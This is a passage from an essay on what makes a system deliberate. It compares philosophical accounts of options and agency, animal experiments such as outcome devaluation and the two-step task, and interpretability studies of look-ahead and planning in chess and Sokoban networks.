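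Another reply requires the comparison to cause the action. Suppose a machine traces both branches of the map, shows the two totals on a screen, and then turns according to a lookup table. It predicts and compares, but it shouldn't pass because the comparison doesn't affect the turn. This requirement is necessary, but it doesn't answer the triviality objection without the other requirement, since a classifier's comparison of scores does cause its answer. Researchers studying networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, have turned requirements like these into conditions they can check inside the network.

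Someone could also require a system to generate its own options. *Options as mentalia* (2026) points out that theories of choice usually begin with a well-defined set of options, although generating that set is a necessary part of acting intentionally. Sourbut similarly thinks that discussions of deliberation focus too much on how systems evaluate candidates and too little on where the candidates come from. McCarthy observes that people often consider a set of options from which they have already pruned actions with obviously bad consequences. When someone mentions a pruned action, they may reply, "I could do that, but I really can't, because...".

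Requiring a system to invent new options would exclude the classifier and the typical Q-learner, because programmers fix their lists of options in advance. But it would also exclude the tracing machine, and even a voter who thinks hard about what each candidate on the ballot would do in office. Natural selection would meet the requirement, because it keeps producing new variants, even though it predicts nothing. The ability to invent options seems better suited to measuring how much a deliberating system can do than to deciding whether a system deliberates.

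A test that requires both predicted consequences and a comparison that determines the action rules out thermostats, tables of scores and ordinary classifiers. Greedy John and a chess program that looks ahead both pass it.

### Which actions are options

According to decision theory, the study of rational choice, you should take your best option, so the theory needs an account of what counts as an option. Curing cancer would be excellent, but it isn't one of your options, because you can't do it. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that being able to do something isn't enough to make it an option. In his example, a hiker called Jane reaches a raging creek. She is in fact able to ford it, and fording it would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. It seems wrong to say that she ought to ford it.

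*Options Must Be External* (Koon 2020) sets out the conditions that Hedden places on options. You must be able to take an option and believe that you can, and anyone with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. To support the last condition, Hedden imagines Jane, who can ford her creek, and a twin in exactly the same state of mind who can't ford hers. If fording were an option for only one of them, neither could use what she knows to work out what she ought to do. Hedden concludes that options are decisions, since both women can decide to ford their creeks whether or not they would get across.

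Koon replies that the outside world can block decisions as well. Imagine a guardian angel who would step in and alter your brain if you were about to decide to jump into a woodchipper. You are then unable to make that decision, although your state of mind is just what it would be without the angel. Koon's more general argument needs no angels:

- For any person at any moment, there could be a mental duplicate who is about to be flattened by an unseen bus.
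- The duplicate has no time to decide anything and so has no options.
- If options depended only on a person's state of mind, the original person would have none either.

Since people plainly do have options, Koon keeps the condition that you must be able to take them and drops the condition that mental duplicates share them. This leaves little reason to restrict options to decisions. Koon suggests that an option is a complete combination of the smallest movements, of muscles or of mind, that a person consciously controls. Everyone then has an enormous number of options, since setting off for Damascus with your left foot first is a different option from setting off with your right.

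Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, agrees with Hedden that options are something like decisions but thinks ordinary descriptions of decisions are too coarse. He uses the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's example of a marksman who controls his aim so finely that he is in effect choosing between thousands of settings of his joints. When the wind picks up, he adjusts his aim, but "I'll shoot at the target" describes his decision both before and after.

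Schwarz's solution starts from a robot that has an internal tag for each command it can send to its motors. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a wall or a slippery floor will stop it from moving left. Its option is then the tag for the command, rather than moving left, because it can't be sure that it will move. The robot predicts that if it picks this tag, it will move left with probability 0.8 and otherwise stay where it is. If it learns that the floor is more likely to be slippery, the 0.8 might fall to 0.5, but the option remains the same. It learns these probabilities by observing what happens after each command.

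This scheme suits the deliberation test well because it clearly separates an option from its predicted outcome. If an AI system can send emails by writing a command, the command is the option, and the email's arrival is an outcome the system may or may not predict. Schwarz's tags resemble Yudkowsky's labels for reachable actions.

Schwarz says that decision theory identifies which available option best fits an agent's goals and information, whatever goes through the agent's mind. The marksman can therefore have thousands of options in the decision theorist's sense while merely reacting to the wind. To pass the deliberation test, however, he would have to represent at least two of those options and compare their outcomes.

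The predicted results also need to differ, because two tags with identical predicted results give a system nothing to weigh. Similarly, McCarthy defines one situation as at least as free as another if every condition you could bring about by a single action in the second you could also bring about in the first, so a second way of producing the same result adds no freedom.

### When represented and real options differ

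Schwarz describes an agent who believes that its options are A and B when they are really A and C. Suppose the tracing machine's map shows 1 point on the left and 5 points on the right. A rockfall has closed the right branch, and a new middle branch that is not on the map leads to 3 points. The machine compares left with right, turns right and hits the rocks. It would be odd to say that the machine ought to have taken the middle branch, which it had no information about, or the right branch, which was closed.

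According to Koon, problems arise when people's actual options differ from the ones they believe they have. If people don't know about their best option, advice to take it can't guide them, and blaming them for missing it seems unfair. If they falsely believe they have an excellent option, they will try to take it and fail. And if they carelessly pass up what they believe is their best option, they may escape criticism only because it wasn't available. Koon argues that no account of options can remove these problems entirely, because what people can do depends partly on what happens in the next moment, which nobody can know infallibly.

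The deliberation test avoids the dispute because only represented options count. The machine that hit the rocks deliberated, and it would have done so even if left had been the only open branch. Similarly, if a developer adds a command for asking a human for help, the new action counts as an option only once the system represents it as an action it could take.

### Desmond's weighing of goals

The systems discussed so far compare actions by a single standard, such as points or wealth. The philosopher Hugh Desmond denies that this is deliberation. In *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, he rejects the common view in biology that an organism is an agent if its behaviour is goal-directed. He argues that if natural selection has already fixed how an animal responds to each situation, the animal causes its own behaviour no more than a robot lawnmower does. He takes deliberation to mean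 weighing several conflicting goals and settling on a course of action that nothing else has decided in advance.

Desmond's model of deliberation is a judge passing sentence, who considers everything relevant about the defendant before deciding. If a rule instead cuts the sentence by 25 per cent for three mitigating factors and 30 per cent for four, a judge who applies it is only calculating, and the person who wrote the rule did the deliberating. Desmond says the same about maximising utility, because whoever assigns a value to each outcome and tells the agent to take the highest has already made the decision. Greedy John, the tracing machine and an ordinary chess program all fail this standard.

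Desmond's animal example is a gazelle grazing as a lion approaches. It has inherited one mechanism for feeding and another for fleeing, and when the lion is at a certain distance, the two are evenly matched. Desmond compares this to symmetry breaking in physics. As a magnet cools below a certain temperature, each region of the metal settles into one magnetic direction, though nothing outside favoured that direction. The gazelle likewise breaks the tie by running or staying. The weighing may just be a competition between mechanisms, so it doesn't have to be mental, and an organism without a nervous system could do it.

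On this account, bacteria might deliberate. *E. coli* has receptors that draw it towards some substances, such as the amino acid aspartate, and drive it away from others, such as leucine. When signals compete, the bacterium sometimes pauses. How strongly a substance attracts it is only loosely related to how much it helps the bacterium grow. Desmond thinks the pausing suggests that the bacterium's goals can be evenly balanced, but bacteria would count as deliberating only if natural selection had not also fixed how they resolve the conflict. Finding out would take detailed studies of individual bacteria, which are still under way.

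Desmond considers the objection that a rock teetering on a ledge also breaks a symmetry when the wind tips it over. He answers that Newton's laws had already determined what the rock would do. Physical laws govern the gazelle too, though, so this can't be the whole difference. Desmond adds that agency is a way of explaining particular behaviour when natural selection can't. But this seems to make the verdict depend on how much biologists know. If they discovered an inherited rule for when gazelles flee, the same gazelle doing the same thing would count as an automaton.

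It is also unclear whether organisms ever go beyond inherited rules in the way the account requires. Desmond points out that some decision problems with incomplete information are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. But those results concern finding the best strategy, and an animal could follow a fixed program in every situation it meets and do less well than the best strategy would.

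Desmond's account and the deliberation test can therefore disagree in both directions. The tracing machine passes the test but fails Desmond's standard. *E. coli* might meet that standard, but on present evidence it fails the test, because competition between receptor signals involves no prediction of the results of swimming one way or the other.

Weighing several goals is compatible with the test. The tracing machine could, for example, rate each branch for both points and danger. But Desmond thinks a fixed formula for trading points against danger would turn its choice into calculation again. That seems too strict an account of human deliberation. Parents who always put their children's safety first have settled their priorities in advance, but they may still have to think hard about which road home is safest.

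## Behavioural experiments that separate weighing from habit

Parents who think hard about the safest road home may take the same road as parents who never think about it. Sion (2026) warns in *Before the Choice* that a correct choice doesn't show how a system made it. Experimenters can still learn something from behaviour by changing the situation so that a system that predicts outcomes would act differently from one that relies on past results.

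### McCarthy's experiment with baffles

McCarthy proposed an experiment in which an ape can move a lever left or right to push a prize off that side of a shelf. The prize then hits a baffle, which deflects it either to the ape or to a rival. The experimenter sets the baffle before each trial, and the ape can see the whole apparatus. An ape that works out where the prize would go will win, but McCarthy recognised that an ape could also win by learning a rule that links each baffle setting to a lever movement.

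He therefore suggested a row of six baffles, which gives 64 settings. If an ape trained on 32 of them and then got the other 32 right without further trial and error, he would conclude that it could predict the successive bounces. The chance of guessing all 32 correctly is 1 in 2³², or about one in 4.3 billion. An ape that was guessing would get 28 or more right only about once in 100,000 attempts.

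Luck is therefore not a serious worry, but a more general rule might be. Suppose the prize can only be on the left or the right at each stage. For the lever always to matter, each baffle must either keep the prize on its side or switch it to the other. The prize then ends on its starting side if an even number of baffles switch it, and on the opposite side if the number is odd. An ape that learned to count the switching baffles could get all 32 new settings right without imagining any of the bounces.

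An ape may be unlikely to discover counting, though this may not be true of a neural network. Adding a third lane would make counting insufficient, because the order of the baffles matters if each one swaps either lanes 1 and 2 or lanes 2 and 3. A prize that starts in lane 1 ends in lane 3 after a 1–2 swap and then a 2–3 swap, but in lane 2 if the swaps come in the opposite order. The two apes could also change seats after training. An ape that follows the bounces should adjust on the first trial, whereas an ape that relies on the count would send the prize to its rival.

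An ape that follows the bounces might still follow only one route. It could predict what pushing left would do, push left if that would bring it the prize, and otherwise push right without predicting the result. The ape would be looking ahead but not comparing two predicted outcomes, so it would not meet the deliberation test. Experimenters could address this by having each lever movement deliver a different amount of food. An ape that knows that left brings three grapes would still need to find out whether right brings one or five.

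Failure would be hard to interpret, because six bounces may be too many for an ape to follow. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same problem for AI systems, since an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it.

### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists have long used a simpler method with rats, called outcome devaluation. They make an outcome less desirable and see whether the animal still works for it. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that didn't depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the other food. In a later test where the lever no longer produced any food,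 the first group pressed less than the control group.

Pressing produced no food during the test, because otherwise the rats could have learned from eating it that pressing was no longer worthwhile. The control group had also acquired an aversion, which later tests confirmed was about as strong, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe a version with two levers that produce pellets of different flavours. After experimenters devalue one flavour, a rat that knows which lever produces which should prefer the other lever. A rat guided only by how much reward each lever has produced would show no preference. This version is closer to the deliberation test than the single-lever one, in which a rat might lose interest in pressing without considering alternatives.

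Rats can fail this test after extensive training under suitable conditions, when their pressing stops responding to devaluation. *Stimulus control of habits* describes an experiment in which rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed as much as other rats while no pellets arrived, but pressed less than the others once pressing produced pellets again. They evidently disliked the pellets, but this didn't affect their pressing until they encountered the pellets again.

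An experimenter could use devaluation to tell the three junction machines apart without reading their programs. After the 5-point token becomes worthless, only the tracing machine changes its turn on the first trial with each map. The cached-value machine changes its turn after a few wasted trips on each map, and the lookup machine never does.

### The two-step task

Devaluation experiments yield few informative observations per animal. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that yields many. Seventeen people each completed 201 trials. Each trial began with a choice between two options, A and B. Option A led to state *a* on 70 per cent of trials and to state *b* on the rest, and option B did the reverse. In either state, the person then chose between two further options, each with its own slowly changing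 chance of paying money.

Suppose you choose A, end up in *b* by the rare route, and win. If you tend to repeat whatever came before a win, you will choose A again. But if you consider where the options lead, you should choose B, because B is the more likely way back to *b*. For example, suppose both states seemed to be worth 0.5 and the win raises your estimate for *b* to 0.6. Then:

value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

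value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The two strategies make opposite predictions only after a rare route:

| Previous trial | Someone who repeats what paid | Someone who looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Common route, win | more likely to repeat the first choice | more likely to repeat it |
| Common route, no win | less likely | less likely |
| Rare route, win | more likely | less likely |
| Rare route, no win | less likely | more likely |

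People used both strategies. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two to each person's choices, the median weight was 61 per cent on learned values and 39 per cent on look-ahead. Individuals varied, and only 10 of the 17 clearly showed the look-ahead pattern. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum reflected both kinds of prediction, although researchers had associated that region with learned values alone. This suggests that the two strategies are not neatly separate in the brain.

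Looking ahead brings almost no benefit in the two-step task. Akam and colleagues simulated agents with the best possible settings, and the one that looked ahead won on 55.7 per cent of trials, while the one that repeated rewarded choices won on 55.8 per cent. Random choice would win on 50 per cent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which examines a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, claims that solving the task requires an internal representation of where the first choices lead. The simulations count against this claim, because the agent that repeated rewarded choices had no such representation and won just as often. The representation helps to explain why people switch after a rare win, but it isn't needed to do well.

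The switching can also occur without planning. Akam and colleagues describe an agent that learns fixed rules such as "after a win in *b*, choose B". Its choices look planned, but the rule maps the last trial's events directly to the next action. In a simplified version of the task, such rules earned more reward than repeating rewarded choices, so heavily trained animals have a reason to learn them.

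*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a remedy in which the common and rare routes are occasionally reversed. When A starts leading mostly to *b*, the fixed rule leads to the wrong choice, but someone who looks ahead can adjust. The problem seems less serious for people who know how the task works, since Akam and colleagues see strong evidence that people look ahead when experimenters explain the routes in advance.

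### Stored predictions that resemble look-ahead

A system can also pass a devaluation test by storing predictions about where it will end up, and not just scores. Researchers call this a successor representation. For each situation s, the system stores M(s, s′), the number of times it expects to visit situation s′ later on, with distant visits counting for less. It then multiplies each entry by the current reward R(s′) and adds up the results:

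V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

Suppose a fourth machine at the junction has stored, for map 7, that left ends at the 5-point token and right at the 1-point token. If the 5-point token becomes worthless, the machine multiplies the same predictions by the new values, gets 0 for left and 1 for right, and turns right at once. It makes the same choice as the tracing machine without following either branch across the map. If instead a wall blocks the left branch, the stored prediction is out of date, and the machine keeps turning left until enough trips have corrected it.

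*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) explains how to test for this difference in mazes modelled on Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. An experimenter can either introduce a new reward or block a familiar path. A successor representation can handle the new reward immediately but not the detour. People in similar experiments adjusted partly to both kinds of change, but better to changed rewards than to changed routes, so they may combine stored predictions with look-ahead.

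Detour tests aren't conclusive either. Russek and colleagues also describe systems that replay past experience between choices and use it to update what they have stored. Such a system might take a detour correctly on its first attempt without computing the new route when it chooses. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to leave very little time between the change and the choice.

It is hard to say whether the fourth machine deliberates. It represents two options, predicts where each leads and compares how good those places are, which seems to be enough for deliberation. Someone who knows by heart that a certain bus goes to the station doesn't have to retrace its route before weighing it against a taxi. But the requirement is that a choice should be able to change in response to both information about where an action leads and information about how good that place is. The machine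 meets only the second part, because news about a blocked branch can't change its choice. Passing a devaluation test is therefore better evidence that a system represents outcomes than that it looks ahead.

### Pauses, hippocampal sweeps and forked tubes

Rats sometimes pause at a choice point in a maze and turn towards one path and then another. Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error, and have treated it as a sign of deliberation. Sion points out that the pause doesn't reveal what the rat is computing. The rat might, for instance, be caught between two equally strong habits. And a rat that doesn't hesitate may still have information about what lies ahead.

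Brain recordings provide more specific evidence. Many cells in the hippocampus are each active when a rat is in a particular place, so researchers can estimate from their activity which place the brain is representing. As Sion recounts, Johnson and Redish reported in 2007 that when rats came to difficult choice points, the represented location briefly moved ahead of the animal, sometimes along one path and then along another.

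These sweeps resemble part of the evidence that would have changed McCarthy's mind about frogs, but he also wanted the frog to choose consistently between the flies it imagined tasting. The sweeps show that the rat's brain represents places along the alternative paths, but not that the rat evaluates those places or that the sweeps influence where it goes. Researchers would need to disrupt or alter the sweeps and find that the rat's choices changed as predicted. Whether the rat is conscious of any of this is a further question.

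Another group of experiments tests whether animals and young children can prepare for two incompatible futures. In *Children's and Apes' Preparatory Responses to Two Mutually Exclusive Possibilities*, Redshaw and Suddendorf (2016) dropped an item into a forked tube, and it could fall out of either of two openings. Most four-year-olds covered both openings on their first try. None of the two-year-olds did, and the eight apes typically covered only one.

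Researchers disagree about why. Leahy and Carey (2020), in *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts*, suggest that young children may imagine one outcome and treat it as what will happen. Engelmann and colleagues (2023), in *Chimpanzees Prepare for Alternative Possible Outcomes*, found that chimpanzees did better when the task was to protect two pieces of food from a human competitor. The chimpanzees were more likely to protect both pieces when the human might try to take either one than when they could tell which one was the target.

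The forked-tube experiment is only indirect evidence about deliberation, because it tests how an animal prepares for different possible events rather than how it chooses between its own possible actions. An ape that can't prepare for two outcomes at once might still weigh two actions by imagining the result of one and then the other, much as a chess program examines its moves in turn. An animal could also cover both openings because it has learned to block every hole it sees.

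### Tests on neural networks and language models

Researchers have given tasks like these to AI systems, but often without the rare routes that help distinguish learned values from look-ahead. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had the language model Llama 3 70B play a two-step game 100 times, with 30 rounds in each game. A model of cached-value learning fitted Llama's choices better than one that considered only immediate rewards, with misfit scores of 2,729 and 2,864 respectively, so the choices reflected later rewards. But a given first choice always led to the same state, so the game had no rare routes, and the main comparison didn't include a look-ahead model.

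*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) comes closer to devaluation by changing how much an outcome is worth to a model. The study gave seven language models pairs of prompts for the same task, such as writing an essay or a translation. The prompts differed only in what would follow if the work succeeded, for example which country's people it would save. Judges who couldn't see the consequences then compared the results. The paper reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour. This is evidence against the simple view that a valued outcome motivates a model as it might motivate a person. It is weaker evidence about deliberation, since a model that already writes as well as it can has no better option to choose.

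Changing an agent's surroundings can also help show whether it is acting from habit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested a language-model agent that had to reach goals in a grid. The agent coped well when the researchers rearranged the grid without making it harder, which suggests that it wasn't just repeating memorised routes. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour, which suggests that it was partly reacting to appearances.

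Sion's own experiment gives a language model a choice very like the one at the junction. The prompt describes two actions, the states each leads through and the rewards at the end, and the model must answer with a single letter. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly in all 60 problems with two-step branches and in 48 of 60 with four-step branches. The much smaller Qwen3-4B got 9 of 16 two-step problems right, which is close to guessing.

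Because the problems were new, stored scores for particular actions can't explain Gemma's success. But the model could have started from the largest reward and followed the rules back to the first action, without working out where the other action led. Sion trained a probe to identify a state on the branch Gemma didn't take, and the probe did much worse than a method that used only features of the text and the model's choice. The probe also failed to identify states named explicitly in the prompt, so its poor performance doesn't show that Gemma ignored the other branch.

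Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared DreamerV2, an agent that learns to predict its surroundings, with two agents that don't. The agents collected rewards from patches that became less productive the longer they stayed, and had to decide when to travel to another patch. DreamerV2 learned to leave at about the times that are optimal under a standard theory of foraging. But an agent could learn good leaving times as a habit, so comparing its behaviour with an ideal shows how well it does without showing how it chooses. The formal behavioural measures of goal-directedness used in alignment research have the same limitation. DreamerV2 imagines future steps while it is learning a policy, then acts on that policy without searching ahead again. Its policy, like Thompson's chess tables, contains the results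 of earlier comparisons.

*From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) provides the clearest warning. Fang and Rajan trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to find rewards in unfamiliar mazes. For each new maze, the network received a record of earlier exploration and had to choose moves towards the reward. In a five-by-five grid, it performed almost optimally after the record had included the reward just once. When the record contained only a roundabout route, the network took a shortcut in over 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent for random moves. Many people would say that a rat that did this had planned a route.

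Fang and Rajan then looked inside the network. If it were planning a path, it should have used its records of the places between its position and the reward. Those records had little influence, and the network still chose correctly when they blocked its access to them. In the grid, it seems to work out the direction of the reward and move that way.

In a second, tree-shaped maze, only 6 of the 127 positions required a move away from the entrance. The network appears to mark its records of the path to the reward in advance, check whether its current position is on that path, and otherwise head back towards the entrance. Neither method compares the predicted results of several moves, so on this evidence the network fails the deliberation test despite its flexible behaviour. A test that required a detour around a wall might have revealed the method used in the grid, since an agent that always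 heads towards the reward would presumably run into the wall.

Another behavioural test is to give a system more time. Some networks that play Sokoban solve more puzzles when they can compute for longer before moving. The extra time could help a network compare moves, but it could also help it work out a direction or update stored information.

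## Alternatives inside game-playing networks

Researchers have looked inside networks that play chess and Sokoban for signs that the networks compare alternative moves. These networks have no hand-written search procedure, so if they compare moves, they learned to do so in training.

### How activation patching works

The chess studies use Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an engine that combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible continuations. Researchers study the network without the search program. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, and by itself it has a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

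The network's skill is weak evidence that it looks ahead, because its developers trained it to reproduce the results of searches. It might just store the results of earlier comparisons, as Thompson's chess tables do.

Activation patching is an intervention that also shows where a network holds the information it uses. Suppose one of the junction machines were a network. It turns left towards the 5-point token on map 7, and right on a copy of the map with the two tokens swapped. You then run it on the original map again, but overwrite the activations at one place in the network with those from the swapped map. If the machine now turns right, that place held information about the tokens that the machine needed for its choice. By repeating this for each place, you can follow the information through the network.

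Leela suits this method because it has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied the method to puzzles with one winning line, made up of a first move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected a weaker network. They measured effects in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that Leela gives to the correct first move.

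The follow-up is the player's best move two turns ahead. Overwriting Leela's activations for the square where it would land, in a middle layer, lowered the log odds of the first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential of the squares with no obvious role lowered the log odds by only 0.55. A probe identified the follow-up with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. These results concern a single line of play, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several.

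### Two lines of play

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this using positions where Leela divides its probability between two first moves. Only 609 of about four million puzzles were suitable. In each, Leela gave at least 30 per cent probability to each of two first moves. After either one, it gave at least 70 per cent to a particular reply and then to a particular follow-up. The player's two first moves and two follow-ups had to land on four different squares so that Cruz could separate their effects. Cruz left out puzzles whose main line ended in checkmate, because Leela seems to process those differently.

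The two lines can be called A and B. Overwriting the square where B's first move lands consistently raised the odds of A's first move. This is expected because Leela computes a move's probability directly from the squares where the move starts and ends. More interestingly, overwriting the square where B's follow-up lands also often raised the odds of A's first move, and the same was true with A and B exchanged. This suggests that Leela used information about a line's later square when it scored that line's first move.

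The rise in A's odds doesn't require information to pass from one line to the other. Suppose Leela gives 45 per cent to each of the two first moves and 10 per cent to everything else. If patching cuts B's first move to 30 per cent and leaves the other scores alone, A's first move rises to about 57 per cent because the probabilities have to add up to 100. We would therefore expect the same result if Leela scored each line separately and compared the scores only at the end. The tracing machine also assesses each branch separately, so separate scoring is compatible with deliberation, as long as each score depends on a prediction.

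Other evidence suggests that the scoring is separate. Leela has a component that often carries information from the follow-up's square back to the first move's square. Cruz found that, in the puzzles with two lines, it did this within each line without mixing them. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split a newer Leela network's activations into features, each of which responds to something specific, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. They found the 100 features with the most influence on each of the network's top two moves. The two sets shared about 13 features, or 7 per cent of all the distinct features in them. In positions where the network clearly preferred one move, silencing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67 per cent on average, but those for the rival move by less than 2 per cent.

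In one example from Lin and colleagues, a move's score depends on a possible consequence. White can checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 29 per cent and another move, a pawn capture, 36 per cent. The checkmate works because Black's rook doesn't defend h7. When they copied the activation for "an enemy rook defends this square" onto h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9 per cent. Information about whether Black could take the queen was evidently affecting the score, but the score also depended on irrelevant information. Silencing a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, which has no bearing on the checkmate, raised the probability of the queen move from 29 to 91 per cent.

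Cruz concedes that the chess results can't settle whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. Suppose B's follow-up lands on a square occupied by an undefended bishop. Leela might work out that the follow-up would capture the bishop. Or it might have learned that a certain kind of first move tends to be good when an undefended bishop is on a square like that, without representing the capture. Patching that square would lower B's score either way.

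The probe's ability to identify the follow-up itself counts somewhat against the second explanation. Cruz also found that the component that carries information back to the first move does similar work for moves further ahead. This too counts somewhat against the second explanation, because it suggests a general method rather than a separate rule for each situation. The effects become weak by the seventh move of a line, counting both players' moves. Cruz suggests testing Leela on chess with slightly altered rules, where a network that works out consequences might adapt better than one that relies on familiar patterns.

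The evidence about alternatives is also thinner than the evidence about single lines. Cruz grouped the puzzles by which squares the moves shared, and the groups in the main results contained 36 to 111 puzzles. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line. Because Cruz selected positions where two moves were almost equally likely, we can't infer from the results how often Leela considers a serious alternative in an ordinary game.

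### Winning moves that Leela drops

The deliberation test also requires the comparison of options to determine the action. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many positions where Leela computes the winning move and then plays a different one. They checked which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle or late layer but no longer did by the end. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

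To test whether failed look-ahead could explain these cases, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' analyses on 8,648 forgotten puzzles. They got similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could still identify the follow-up in up to 79 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent for puzzles that Leela solves. Patching the follow-up's square still lowered the odds of the correct first move.

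The problem seems to be a learned preference for cautious play. In 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves giving up a piece, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations in a late layer so that reducing the opponent's threats counted for less. Leela then solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment added 519 correct solutions and lost 129 that Leela had found without it.

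Besides choosing moves, Leela estimates a player's chance of winning from any position it receives. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, it gave the player a better chance after the correct move than after the move it chose. By McCarthy's second formula, a system that preferred the position after the correct move would have played that move. So in these puzzles Leela's choice doesn't follow its own evaluation of the results, even though it has computed the winning continuation. This makes it harder to argue that Leela is still deliberating, like a person who sees a brilliant sacrifice, thinks about the risk and decides on something safer.

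Leela's choices on the forgotten puzzles also departed from its training target. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training data on these puzzles, the search put 93 per cent of its weight on the correct move. Leela's preference for caution is probably sensible in most positions it met in training, but it carries over to unusual positions where it does harm. For the deliberation test, researchers therefore have to find look-ahead inside a network and also check, case by case, whether it determined the action.

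### Plans in a Sokoban network

Leela learned from the results of searches, so its developers arguably supplied the comparisons indirectly. The Sokoban networks had no search results to learn from. In Sokoban, a player moves around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks learned by trial and error from rewards for placing boxes and finishing puzzles. They use a design called DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A DRC network repeats its internal computation several times before each move but has no explicit model of the game.

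*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for saying that such a network plans. The network must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions; it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences; and the plans must influence what it does. These conditions are slightly weaker than the deliberation test, since a system could meet them by forming just one plan, checking that it works and carrying it out.

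For the first condition, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if these ever happen. For each square, a probe received only the network's 32 activations for that square in a given layer. These probes did far better than probes that received the board itself, so the network had already computed much of the answer. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing.

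The evidence for the second condition comes mostly from watching these arrows change. In one example, the arrows first trace an obvious but blocked route for a box, then shift to a longer one that works. In another, the network reassigns a box to a different target. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Bush and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative. It suggests that the network rejects bad plans, but a plan could also change because a later stage of computation corrects an earlier one without predicting where the first plan would have led.

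Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 puzzles, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation. The probes' predictions of what it would later do became more accurate as the rounds went on, so the network was using the time to improve its plan. The benefit of extra time appeared at about the same stage of training as the plans themselves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of puzzles solved rose by 4.7 per cent when a DRC network received the starting position ten times before it moved. It also reports that these networks often pause unprompted, and that their plans change faster during the pauses. The probes give researchers a fairly good idea of what the network is computing when it pauses, which they don't have for a rat pausing in a maze.

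### Steering the player onto the longer route

Bush and colleagues tested the third condition by changing the plan and observing what the network did. They designed 25 puzzles in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and 25 in which the player could push a box to its target by a short or long route. They rotated and reflected each puzzle to produce 200 of each type. When they did not intervene, the network took the short route.

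Each probe had learned a pattern of activations for every answer it could give, such as "left" or "never". The researchers added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to one square at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size. They repeated this with five trained and five random probes, and the average success rates were as follows:

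| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probes | Player's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers controlled the player's route most reliably, succeeding in at least nine cases out of ten whichever layer they changed. The box's route was harder to control, and in the first layer the advantage over random patterns was modest. The random patterns' success rates also varied widely. For the player's route in the third layer, they averaged 27.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so some of the patterns must have worked quite often.

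The intervention supplied only the first step of the long route, and the network filled in the rest. This is good evidence that the network's behaviour depends on its plan and that it can complete a plan from a starting point. It is not evidence that the network compared the two routes, because the researchers blocked the short one. A similar test of evaluation would leave both routes open and change what the network predicted about one of them.

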